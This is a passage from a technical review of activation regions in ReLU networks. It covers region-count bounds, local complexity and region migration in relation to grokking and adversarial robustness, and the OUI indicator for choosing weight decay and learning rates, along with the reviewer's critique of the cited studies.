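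Their other measure, "informativeness", avoids the problem. It is the share of the uncertainty about the class that a unit's state removes, and it is 0 for the unit in this example. An on/off state carries at most 1 bit, while identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.32 bits, so informativeness can't exceed 0.30. Informativeness rose in every layer and later declined slightly, so units do gain information about the class. But individual units remained poor predictors of the digit, even in networks that classified more than 95 percent of the images correctly.

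## Measuring how densely regions surround the data

Pattern counts, entropies and flip rates use only the network's states at the probe inputs, so they don't measure how close an input is to a region boundary. In the three-unit example network, changing the third unit's bias from −1 to −1.9 moves its boundary from the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ to $x_1 + x_2 = 1.9$. All four XOR corners keep their patterns, so every statistic computed from those patterns stays the same. But the boundary is now 0.07 from the corner (1, 1) instead of 0.71, so a much smaller change to that input switches the unit.

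Counting all the regions in the input space has the opposite weakness, because most of them may be far from any data. Some researchers have therefore measured how many boundaries pass close to each data point. Their results led to the claim that boundaries move away from the data late in training, and that this explains some delayed improvements in a network's performance.

### How many regions a typical network has

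Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper limit on the average number of activation regions in a network with random weights. Let $N$ be the number of ReLU units, $n$ the number of inputs, and $C$ a cube in the input space whose sides exceed some minimum length. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of regions in } C]}{\mathrm{vol}(C)} \le \begin{cases} (TN)^n / n! & \text{if } N \ge n \\ 2^N & \text{if } N \le n \end{cases}$$

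for some constant $T$. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The weights have a continuous probability distribution.
- The biases also have one, even when all the weights and the other biases are known.
- Pre-activations are not too steep. For every $m$, the average $m$-th power of the length of a unit's gradient is at most $C_{\text{grad}}^m$.
- Biases do not cluster. The joint density of any $k$ biases, given everything else, is at most $C_{\text{bias}}^k$.

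The constant $T$ depends only on $C_{\text{grad}}$ and $C_{\text{bias}}$. The theorem does not cover networks with shared weights, such as convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result to hold for them.

The formula does not depend on depth, although the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For example, a network with one input and ten layers of two units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 ten times, which produces $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ regions from 20 units. A typical network with 20 units divides a line into only about 20 regions. With one input, a new region begins wherever some unit's pre-activation crosses zero, so producing hundreds of regions from 20 units requires pre-activations that cross zero many times. This takes either very steep pre-activations or precisely matched slopes and biases, and random weights rarely produce either.

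The limit is much less informative for high-dimensional inputs. For 1,000 units and images of 784 pixels, the formula gives about $10^{421}$ even with $T = 1$, which is more than the $2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}$ patterns that 1,000 units can produce. The theorem is more useful for a line or plane through the input space. If inputs vary only within a plane, the network effectively has two inputs, and the expected number of regions is about $N^2/2$.

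The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trained network has few regions. It allows weights to depend on one another, as they do after training, but nothing in training keeps gradients small or biases spread out. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted the regions in trained networks.

### Exact counts in a plane

Their procedure for counting regions exactly starts with a polygon in the plane and adds the network's units one at a time, from the first hidden layer to the last. The next unit's pre-activation is affine on each region found so far, so the unit's boundary cuts a region in two exactly when the pre-activation has different signs at the region's corners. The procedure also works in higher dimensions, but the number of regions to store grows roughly as $N$ to the power of the dimension.

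For networks trained on MNIST, Hanin and Rolnick counted activation regions on planes through the origin and two training images, averaging over five planes and ten training runs. With $N$ neurons, the count started near $N^2/2$, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. It dipped slightly during training and then recovered.

They also tried tasks for which extra regions should help. Networks with three layers of 32 units had to memorise random labels for points in a plane, over 2,000 epochs. The networks started with about 4,608 regions, again $N^2/2$. This number rose more when there was more to memorise, except on the hardest task, which the networks failed to learn. It never exceeded a small multiple of its initial value.

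Qi and Wei (2023) ran this kind of experiment for much longer in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*. The table gives their region counts for a network with three layers of 32 units, trained on points with random labels.

| Training points | Before training | Epoch 100 | Epoch 5,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,176 | 2,108 | 2,455 |
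| 500 | 1,151 | 1,549 | 3,616 | 4,212 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,244 | 2,667 | 3,138 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,423 | 1,519 | 1,953 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 325 | 344 | 605 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 79 | 51 | 35 |

The initial counts are a quarter of Hanin and Rolnick's, perhaps because Qi and Wei counted regions only in the square that contains the data.

With up to 500 points, more data led to more regions. With 5,000 or 10,000 points, the network could no longer fit the labels and lost most of its regions. Larger datasets take more training steps per epoch, but that doesn't explain the loss, because the counts differ greatly even after a similar number of steps. With batches of 32, the network trained on 200 points had 2,108 regions after about 35,000 steps (epoch 5,000), while the one trained on 10,000 points had 79 after about 31,000 steps (epoch 100).

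A network can therefore have a low count either because it failed to learn or because it found a simple solution. On two interlocking half-moons, a dataset with a regular structure, a network with three layers of 64 units went from 4,112 to 7,082 regions in 100 epochs. None of these totals show whether the new regions lie near the data.

### Counting the boundaries near one input

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, introduced an approximate measure that works in large networks. Their local complexity is the number of unit boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of an input. The estimate takes four steps:

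1. Choose $P$ random directions at right angles to one another. Along each direction, place one point on either side of the input at distance $r$. The $2P$ points are the corners of a small solid, which is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three.
2. Compute the first layer's pre-activations at all the corners, and count the units whose pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others.
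3. Apply ReLU, pass the results to the next layer, and count again. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Add up the counts over all layers, and average the totals over many inputs.

In the example network, the input (0.5, 0.2), two axis-parallel directions and $r = 0.25$ give a diamond with corners (0.75, 0.2), (0.25, 0.2), (0.5, 0.45) and (0.5, −0.05). The second unit's pre-activation is −0.05 at the last corner and positive at the others, so its boundary crosses the diamond. The first unit is on at every corner and the third is off at all of them. The local complexity is therefore 1. With $r = 0.35$, the diamond also reaches the third unit's boundary, and the count rises to 2.

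The diamond's orientation also matters. If the diamond with $r = 0.25$ turns by 45 degrees, the third unit's boundary crosses it and the second unit's doesn't. Averaging over many inputs with random directions reduces this effect.

In the first layer, the sign test is exact, because a flat boundary crosses the solid only if it separates some corners from others. In later layers, the test may be inexact, because it still checks only the corners and earlier layers may have bent the interior. Humayun and colleagues measured this distortion in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and found it small for $r$ up to 0.014. They mostly used $r = 0.005$ and $P = 25$, with about 1,000 inputs of each kind.

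Local complexity counts boundaries as an approximation to the number of regions. Ten straight lines can divide a neighbourhood in the plane into anything from 11 to 56 regions, depending on how many of them intersect there. Humayun and colleagues checked the approximation against exact region counts from SplineCam, a program that computes a network's regions within a plane. They used a three-layer network with 200 units per layer, 500 training images and 20 checkpoints, and found that both measures followed the same trend over training.

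One advantage over pattern entropy is that the region density measured around one input doesn't depend on the number of other inputs, so it can keep changing even when every probe input already has its own pattern.

However, the neighbourhoods are extremely small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and 25 random directions cover few of the ways it can change. The measure typically detects a flat boundary only if its distance from the image is below about 4 percent of $r$, so it is much more sensitive to boundaries that almost touch the data than to those farther away.

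### The density falls, rises and falls again

Humayun and colleagues used local complexity to study grokking, in which a network's test accuracy rises long after it has fitted the training data. They also looked for a similar delay in robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Their attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes an image in the direction that raises the loss while keeping every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. They tried $\epsilon$ from 0.03 to 0.20.

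The main experiments all used the Adam optimiser without batch normalisation. Local complexity usually went through three phases. It fell early in training, then rose around training and test points, generally until the network fitted the training data. Then it fell again. The first fall was missing in some runs, including those that started from enlarged weights.

In one run, a fully connected network with four layers of 200 units trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. The second fall began after about 10,000 steps, around when accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise. A ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, also began to gain robustness on CIFAR-10 after about 10,000 steps. By 200,000 steps, its accuracy on adversarial examples was almost as high as on ordinary test images. Humayun and colleagues call this late gain delayed robustness.

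During the second fall, the density also dropped around random points, so the boundaries had to be gathering somewhere else. To find them, Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam on planes through three training images. Many boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In one network, two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two squares of the same area farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. The researchers call this movement region migration.

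Humayun and colleagues propose that migration causes robustness, because the network becomes affine over larger areas around each image and changes class sharply only at the decision boundary. But the attacks cover much larger distances than the neighbourhoods do. An attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves the image a distance of $0.03 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 1.7$, more than 300 times the usual neighbourhood radius of 0.005. The second fall therefore doesn't show directly that the space an attack searches has fewer boundaries. The plane images are better evidence for this, because they cover much larger distances, though only in two dimensions. Humayun and colleagues also report similar trends with larger radii.

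A large affine region isn't enough for robustness either, because its affine map can be steep.

### What brings the migration forward or delays it

Humayun and colleagues varied the network, the data and the training. The table shows how each change affected when the network became robust.

| Change | Network and data | Onset of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
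| Width from 20 to 2,000 units | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Correctly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Earlier |
| Randomly labelled images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | Fully connected, MNIST | Later |
| Batch normalisation added | ResNet18 and a convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Much later or never |

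With random labels, the rise in local complexity lasted longer before the second fall began. A network has to memorise each random label separately, so more images take longer to fit. Migration may start earlier in wider and deeper networks because they fit the data sooner. Fitting time doesn't so easily explain why adding correctly labelled images helps, because 60,000 images shouldn't take fewer steps to fit than 1,000.

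The results for depth and weight decay are less clear than the table suggests. According to a figure caption in the paper, deeper fully connected networks reach a higher peak density, but according to the appendix they reach a lower one. In the main text, weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step) can delay or hasten migration depending on its strength, but the appendix mentions only a delay or a missing second fall.

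Batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from a unit's values, which places the unit's boundary near the middle of the data unless the learned shift moves it away again. This explains why Humayun and colleagues found higher local complexity with batch normalisation. In a ResNet18 trained with it on the full ImageNet dataset, the density kept rising. This continued rise conflicts with "always" in the paper's title, and it means that the three phases may not occur in the many image classifiers that use batch normalisation.

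### Shorter runs and moving policies

An earlier study, *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020), found only the first fall and the rise. It computed an upper bound on the number of regions in a ball of radius $r$ around each data point. The algorithm bounds, layer by layer, how far each pre-activation can move within the ball. If $c$ units could change sign, the ball meets at most $2^c$ regions, so it lies in a single region when $c = 0$.

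They trained networks with two or three hidden layers to distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in images reduced to 6 by 6 pixels. Over 20 epochs, the average limit around data points fell for several epochs and then rose, which agrees with the first two phases that Humayun and colleagues saw. The experiment was too short to reach the third phase, since 10,000 steps on 1,000 images in batches of 200 amount to 2,000 epochs.

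The later rise is uncertain, though, because larger weights increase the distance that the algorithm allows each pre-activation to move, which can raise the limit even if no boundary comes closer. Zhu and colleagues also counted the points with $c = 0$, for which the limit is exact. But larger weights can lower this count too, because the algorithm may then fail to prove that a ball lies in one region.

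In reinforcement learning, a network learns to choose actions by trial and error. Cohan and colleagues found in 2022 that region density decreased during training along trajectories, the sequences of states a network passes through, according to Patel and Montúfar (2025) in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. As a network learns, its actions take it through different states and perhaps over longer distances, so the density along its current path can fall even if no region boundary moves. Measuring density along the same fixed trajectories at every checkpoint would separate this effect from changes in the regions themselves.

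### A version of local complexity for proofs

Patel and Montúfar wanted a definition of region density that they could prove results about. They add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every bias, which shifts the region boundaries slightly. The density at an input $x$ is the expected amount of boundary in a tiny ball around $x$, divided by the ball's volume. In two dimensions, this is boundary length per unit area. Local complexity is the average density over the data distribution.

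They show that this average is approximately

$$\mathrm{LC} \approx \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\, \lVert \nabla z_i(x) \rVert \; \rho_i(z_i(x)) \; g_i(x) \,\big].$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is unit $i$'s weighted sum before the bias, and $\rho_i$ is the probability density of the noisy threshold that the sum must exceed to turn the unit on. The factor $g_i(x)$ is 1 if the unit can affect the output through active units in later layers, and 0 otherwise. A unit therefore contributes most when its sum is close to its threshold.

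For the example network at (0.5, 0.2) with $\sigma = 0.1$, the first unit contributes almost nothing, the second 0.54 and the third 0.06. The total boundary length is about 0.60 per unit area.

Unlike the boundary count of Humayun and colleagues, this measure can change when no boundary moves. Suppose we multiply the second unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The boundaries stay in place, but noise of 0.1 now shifts that unit's boundary only a tenth as far, and its contribution drops from 0.54 to practically zero. Shrinking all the incoming weights and biases far enough also lowers the measure towards zero. A fall in this version of local complexity therefore doesn't prove that regions have migrated.

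Patel and Montúfar prove several bounds. One relates local complexity to local rank, the average number of independent directions in which a layer's pre-activations change when the input changes. If $n_0$ is the number of inputs, $C_{\text{grad}}$ an upper limit on the units' gradients, $C_{\text{bias}} = 1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, and $\mathrm{LR}_l$ the local rank of layer $l$, then

$$\mathrm{LC} \le n_0 \, C_{\text{bias}} \, C_{\text{grad}} \sum_l \sqrt{\mathrm{LR}_l}.$$

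Networks whose layers vary in few directions therefore have a lower ceiling on local complexity, provided that their gradients don't grow.

Another bound concerns total variation, which Patel and Montúfar define as the average steepness of the network's output over the data. Apart from correction terms, total variation is at most a constant times local complexity. The constant includes the largest factor by which later layers can magnify a change. If training makes those layers steeper, total variation can rise while local complexity falls, and Patel and Montúfar observed complicated relations between the two. Their proof that low total variation rules out nearby adversarial examples covers only networks with a single input. For images, they argue for the link to robustness and support it with experiments.

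One of these experiments used a four-layer network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images from initial weights twice the usual size. Local complexity and total variation dropped late in training, while robustness rose.

### What is proved about weight decay

Weight decay is linked to local complexity through representation cost, the smallest overall weight size with which a network could compute the same function. Patel and Montúfar give an upper bound on local complexity that grows as the representation cost raised to the power of the number of layers. As printed, the bound can't hold for all weights. Dividing the output weights by 1,000 reduces the representation cost but leaves every hidden unit, and so the local complexity, unchanged. The bound needs a further condition, for example that the weights are already close to the smallest possible size.

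Patel and Montúfar also bound the local complexity of the network with the smallest weights that still classifies every training example correctly by a fixed margin, but they don't prove that training reaches this network.

The direct link to grokking is heuristic. It relies on an earlier proof by other researchers that training with weak weight decay can have an early stage in which the weights stay near their initial values and a later stage in which they approach a small-weight solution. That proof requires smooth networks, and ReLU networks have kinks. If the result carried over, the late-stage limit on local complexity would be proportional to $\log(1/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Raising $\lambda$ a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, would then only halve the limit.

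In Patel and Montúfar's experiments, stronger weight decay typically led to lower local complexity. Humayun and colleagues also found a lower peak with strong weight decay, but the second fall came later or not at all. Weight decay may therefore keep the density low throughout training without causing boundaries to migrate late.

### Does region migration explain grokking?

Humayun and colleagues write that grokking always occurs during region migration. Most of their evidence concerns delayed robustness. Their evidence for delayed test accuracy comes from two special cases: an MNIST network whose initial weights they multiplied by eight, and transformers trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around after a fixed number.

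Their own experiments with random labels show that migration isn't sufficient for better test accuracy. Networks trained on random labels also went through the second fall in density, though later. Their boundaries moved even though random labels follow no rule that could carry over to new images.

Grokking doesn't always require migration either. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that it can occur in ridge regression, a linear model trained with weight decay. The model first overfits, its error on new data stays high for a long time, and eventually that error becomes arbitrarily small. A linear model computes one affine function everywhere, so it has no region boundaries to migrate. Xu and colleagues also found that their formulas for the length of the delay described experiments with nonlinear networks. Migration could still play a role in ReLU networks, but a general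 explanation of grokking can't depend on it.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting that would make a good test. A transformer learns addition modulo 97 from half of the 9,409 possible pairs. It groks when the split is random, but validation accuracy stays low when $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ always fall in the same half, even though the model, optimiser and amount of data are the same. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds.

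They used the split to test other proposed signs of grokking. Sudden spikes in the training loss occurred even without grokking, so spikes aren't a sufficient sign. The training set was the same size in both cases, so its size isn't sufficient either. Measuring local complexity on both splits would show whether its second fall distinguishes a network that will generalise from one that won't.

de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, cite local complexity in support of a theory that networks first fit the data and then discard unnecessary detail. But their experiments measure how much information hidden layers retain about the input, not the density of boundaries, so they don't independently confirm region migration.

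The evidence for delayed robustness is stronger. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, again found that robustness and the second fall occur together, in a range of networks that includes residual networks and transformers. They attribute the fall to massive activations, which are a few values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest. A unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ has its boundary at a distance of

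$$\frac{|w \cdot h + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

from the previous layer's output $h$. If one entry of $h$ is very large and the unit gives it enough weight, the distance is large too, and small changes in the other entries don't switch the unit.

To test this, they set the largest activations to zero in three trained networks: a small vision transformer, a GPT model trained on Shakespeare's text, and Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The table gives the values before and after. Consistency is the share of predictions, correct or not, that an attack does not change.

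| Network | Local complexity | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 47.6 → 62.0 | 39.8% → 21.9% | 71.9% → 59.4% |
| GPT | 11.7 → 43.1 | 59.4% → 2.0% | 63.5% → 26.0% |
| Pythia 160M | 2,483 → 3,256 | 6.6% → 1.0% | 41.2% → 21.1% |

Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations changed all three measures very little. The experiment is good evidence that massive activations keep boundaries away from the data, but weaker evidence that this distance makes a network robust. Zeroing the largest activations also destroyed much of the network's accuracy, and a damaged network may be easier to attack for other reasons. The random activations were presumably much smaller, so zeroing them did little damage. A fairer comparison would zero enough ordinary activations to cause the same loss of accuracy and check whether consistency falls as far.

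### Regions as units of interpretation

Some researchers also use regions to explain what a network computes. In 2022, Black and colleagues proposed a "polytope lens" (a polytope is a flat-sided shape), which treats regions rather than individual neurons as the basic units of interpretation.

Humayun and colleagues also relate local complexity to circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Within a region, the active units and the weights between them form a subnetwork that computes one affine function. Crossing a boundary usually adds one unit to this subnetwork or removes one. Local complexity can therefore serve as a rough measure of how many different subnetworks handle inputs close to a given one. After region migration, fewer subnetworks handle the inputs around each training image, especially in the deeper layers.

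This idea fits regions better than it fits circuits in the usual sense. Researchers generally look for circuits that a network reuses across many inputs, whereas a large network can have a separate region for nearly every input. An explanation with a manageable number of parts would therefore have to group regions, as Cheng and colleagues grouped similar patterns. But the on/off states alone aren't enough to determine which regions compute similar functions.

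## Judging weight decay and learning rate early in training

The late fall in region density appears only after thousands of training steps. People choosing a network's training settings need a signal much sooner, because stopping a poor run after a tenth of its steps saves nine tenths of its compute. A research group based mainly in Valencia has proposed a statistic computed from on/off states for this purpose and applied it to the learning rate and the strength of weight decay.

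In its basic form, weight decay shrinks the weights by adding a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ is a coefficient. If $\lambda$ is too small, the network may overfit, meaning that it memorises details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. If $\lambda$ is too large, the network underfits, meaning that it fits even the training examples poorly. People usually choose $\lambda$ by training several networks with different values of $\lambda$ and comparing their accuracy on held-back validation data.

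### Comparing the patterns of pairs of inputs

Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2025), in *OUI Need to Talk About Weight Decay*, introduced the Overfitting-Underfitting Indicator (OUI), which needs neither labels nor validation data. For two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, let $d_l(i,j)$ be the share of units in layer $l$ whose states differ. OUI averages this share over pairs of inputs and over the $L$ hidden layers, but caps it at one half:

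$$\mathrm{OUI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \operatorname*{mean}_{i<j} \; 2\min\big(d_l(i,j),\ 0.5\big).$$

The result is 0 if all inputs have the same pattern, and 1 if every pair of inputs differs in at least half the units of every layer. Sampling 28 random pairs from every tenth batch was enough, and the calculation took 3.6 percent of the training time.

Fernández-Hernández and colleagues interpret a low OUI as underfitting, because a ReLU network applies a single affine map to inputs that share one pattern. They also wrongly claim the converse, that OUI is 0 whenever the network is linear on the training set. The two-unit network $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ is linear, but the inputs −1 and 1 have the patterns 01 and 10, so OUI is 1.

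They interpret a high OUI as overfitting, since it indicates very specific activation patterns. But a network can have a high OUI without memorising anything. If coin flips decided the states of 64 units for each input, OUI would be about 0.95.

### How evenly each unit splits a batch

A second version, which Fernández-Hernández, Dolz and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Learning Rates Go Wrong*, drops the pairs. If $s_j$ of the $B$ inputs in a batch turn unit $j$ on, the value for a layer of $d$ units is

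$$\mathrm{OUI} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\min(s_j,\ B - s_j)}{\lfloor B/2 \rfloor}.$$

Suppose a layer has three units and receives eight inputs, of which 4 activate the first unit, 7 activate the second and none activate the third. Each unit splits the inputs into an active and an inactive group, and the smaller groups contain 4, 1 and 0 inputs. Dividing these by 4, the largest size the smaller group can have, gives scores of 1, 0.25 and 0, so OUI is $(1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 \approx 0.42$.

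The batch version is faster to compute, but like a sum of single-unit entropies, it ignores dependence between units and so doesn't detect redundancy. Suppose four of the eight inputs turn on every unit in a layer, and the other four turn on none. Each unit splits the batch evenly, so OUI is 1, its maximum, even though the layer has only two patterns and a pattern entropy of 1 bit. The pairwise version gives 0.57, because 16 of the 28 pairs differ in every unit and the other 12 don't differ at all.

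### Weight decay in three image classifiers

The 2025 paper tested the pairwise version on three convolutional networks, each trained from scratch with several strengths of weight decay. DenseNet-BC-100 was trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, for 200 epochs with seven values of $\lambda$. EfficientNet-B0 was trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet for 150 epochs, and ResNet-34 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet for 90 epochs. The table gives the approximate OUI for weak, good and strong decay, with the best validation accuracy where the paper's text gives it.

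| Network | Weak decay | Best decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC-100 | 0.9 ($\lambda \le 3.16 \times 10^{-4}$) | 0.7 ($10^{-3}$ and $3.16 \times 10^{-3}$), accuracy 78.8–79.5% | Below 0.6 ($\lambda \ge 10^{-2}$) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.8 ($\lambda \le 10^{-4}$) | 0.65 ($3.16 \times 10^{-4}$), accuracy 62.3% | Below 0.6 ($\lambda \ge 10^{-3}$) |
| ResNet-34 | 0.7 ($3.16 \times 10^{-6}$) | 0.65 ($3.16 \times 10^{-5}$), accuracy 73.8% | Below 0.6 ($10^{-3}$), accuracy 47.3% |

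The DenseNet curves had separated by about epoch 30, or 15 percent of training. With the best weight decay, ResNet-34's OUI had settled by epoch 10. From these results, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues recommend a weight decay that brings OUI to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Within each set of runs, OUI mostly fell as weight decay rose. Ranking the runs by OUI therefore adds little, because it nearly reproduces their order by weight decay, which the experimenter already knows. The more useful claim is that a fixed range of OUI marks the best decay, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers found the range in the same three experiments they cite to support it. They describe the DenseNet run with $\lambda = 3.16 \times 10^{-4}$ as having an OUI near 0.9, yet they include that value of $\lambda$ in the region where OUI "consistently" lies between 0.6 and 0.8. On ImageNet, values of $\lambda$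 from $3.16 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3.16 \times 10^{-4}$, a hundredfold span, all gave an OUI of about 0.65 to 0.7, so OUI could be used there to rule out very strong decay but not to choose among these values.

The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. It also doesn't compare OUI with other early signals, such as validation accuracy at the same epoch, so it is unclear how much OUI would help someone who has validation data.

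The range also doesn't apply to the batch version. If the units of a wide layer switch independently and each is on for a share $p \le 1/2$ of the inputs, the pairwise version is about $4p(1-p)$ and the batch version is $2p$. Pairwise values of 0.6 to 0.8 then correspond to batch values of about 0.37 to 0.55.

It is also uncertain why weight decay lowers OUI. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues argue that large weights make on/off states volatile and small weights make them uniform. But rescaling a unit by a positive factor doesn't change its state, so the size of the weights can't be the whole explanation. Weight decay may also act through the learning rate. In a network whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its weights, larger weights have smaller gradients, as *SingularClip* (2026) explains, so training slows as the weights grow. Weight decay limits that growth and keeps the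 steps larger relative to the weights, which could change how units switch on and off.

### Learning rates in reinforcement learning

The PPO study tested whether the batch version could be used to judge learning rates. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how much one update can change an agent's behaviour. It trains an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which helps train the actor by estimating how much reward will follow.

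Fernández-Hernández and colleagues first relate the learning rate $\eta$ to flips. For small steps, they derive

$$P(\text{flip}) \approx \eta \, f(0) \, \mathbb{E}|U|,$$

where $f(0)$ is the probability density of the pre-activation at zero and $U$ is the rate at which the update moves it. This describes an average over many inputs or runs, so it doesn't contradict the local stability result for a single input.

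Many of a unit's states can flip without changing OUI. For example, a unit that is on for four of eight inputs may turn off for two of them and on for two others. Half of its states have then flipped, but it still splits the batch evenly. OUI changes only if more states flip in one direction than in the other, so it can distinguish a network that keeps reorganising from one whose units are getting stuck.

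The experiments covered three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and crossing an empty room using image inputs. For each task, the researchers trained agents at 13 learning rates with ten random seeds each, for 390 runs in total. The probe inputs were 1,024 states (512 in the room task) visited by a randomly acting agent.

At low learning rates, the critic's OUI stayed high and barely changed, and the agents learned slowly. At high rates, many of the critic's units became almost always on or almost always off. The actor's OUI eventually fell too, and the rewards dropped. The most successful agents had an actor with high OUI and a critic with intermediate OUI. These differences were already visible after 10 percent of training.

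Fernández-Hernández and colleagues then used the measurements at 10 percent to select promising runs. They counted a run as successful if its final reward was in the top fifth for its task. The OUI rule kept runs with high actor OUI and intermediate critic OUI. The other rules used early reward, the flip rate, and two standard PPO statistics that measure how much an update changes the agent's behaviour. A rule can more easily achieve a high success rate by keeping fewer runs, so the table compares rules that kept similar shares of the successful runs. Each entry is the share of selected runs that succeeded, which would be about 0.2 under random selection.

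| Successful runs found | Early reward | Flip rate | OUI | Early reward and OUI | Best rule without OUI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 15–20% | – | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 20–25% | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 25–30% | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The most impressive figure, a precision of 0.82, means that 9 of the 11 selected runs succeeded. If one of those nine had failed, the precision would have been 0.73. The rule that selected them also discards almost nine tenths of the successful runs, which is acceptable if one only needs a single good agent. When the rules had to find more than a fifth of the successful runs, combining OUI with early reward was worse than OUI alone, which was at most slightly better than the best rule without OUI.

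The learning-rate study provides stronger evidence than the weight-decay study because it uses ten seeds per setting and compares OUI with real competitors. But it doesn't show whether OUI only identifies good learning rates or also identifies the better seeds at a given learning rate. Selecting among runs with the same learning rate would test this. The tasks and networks are also small, with at most 128 units per fully connected layer.

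### Adjusting weight decay layer by layer

Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *OUIDecay*, went from measuring OUI to acting on it. Their method computes the batch version for each layer every 500 steps and gives layer $i$ the coefficient

$$\lambda_i = \lambda_{\text{base}}\left[0.67 + 4.33\,\frac{\mathrm{OUI}_i - \mathrm{OUI}_{\min}}{\mathrm{OUI}_{\max} - \mathrm{OUI}_{\min} + \varepsilon}\right],$$

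where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The layer with the lowest OUI gets 0.67 times the base decay and the layer with the highest gets 5 times. The rule uses only the differences between layers and has no target value. It can therefore magnify differences that mean little. If all layers had an OUI between 0.70 and 0.71, their decay coefficients would still differ by a factor of more than seven.

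The comparison covered four convolutional networks with two base values each. The baselines were fixed weight decay and AdaDecay, an earlier method that adjusts decay according to the gradients. The table gives the best validation loss, averaged over three seeds (lower is better).

| Network and dataset | Base decay | Fixed | AdaDecay | OUIDecay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, Stanford Cars | $10^{-5}$ | 1.27 | 1.29 | 1.17 |
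| EfficientNet-B0, Stanford Cars | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| ResNet50, Food101 | $10^{-2}$ | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| ResNet50, Food101 | $5 \times 10^{-2}$ | 1.02 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | $5 \times 10^{-2}$ | 1.37 | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | $10^{-1}$ | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

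OUIDecay had the lowest or joint lowest loss in seven of the eight settings. However, it also applies more weight decay overall, with an average coefficient about 2.8 times the base if the layers' OUI values are spread evenly. It is therefore fairer to compare OUIDecay at the lower base value with fixed decay at the higher one. In that comparison, OUIDecay has slightly lower loss for EfficientNet-B0 (1.17 against 1.20) and DenseNet121 (1.33 against 1.35), and slightly higher loss for ResNet50 (1.03 against 1.02) and MobileNetV2 (0.36 against 0.35).

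Fixed decay also worked better at the higher base value in all four networks, so an even higher value might have matched OUIDecay's best results. The researchers included the second base value to rule out such a rescaling effect, but two values aren't enough when the higher one still gives a lower loss. They also chose the 500-step interval and the scaling range partly from validation results on EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet50, which gives OUIDecay a small advantage on those networks.

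Randomly shuffling the decay coefficients between layers would test whether OUI matters at all. The total decay would stay similar, but each layer's decay would no longer depend on its activation states. If the loss stayed equally low, the extra decay would explain the improvement. The paper doesn't include this control.

### Dead and dormant units

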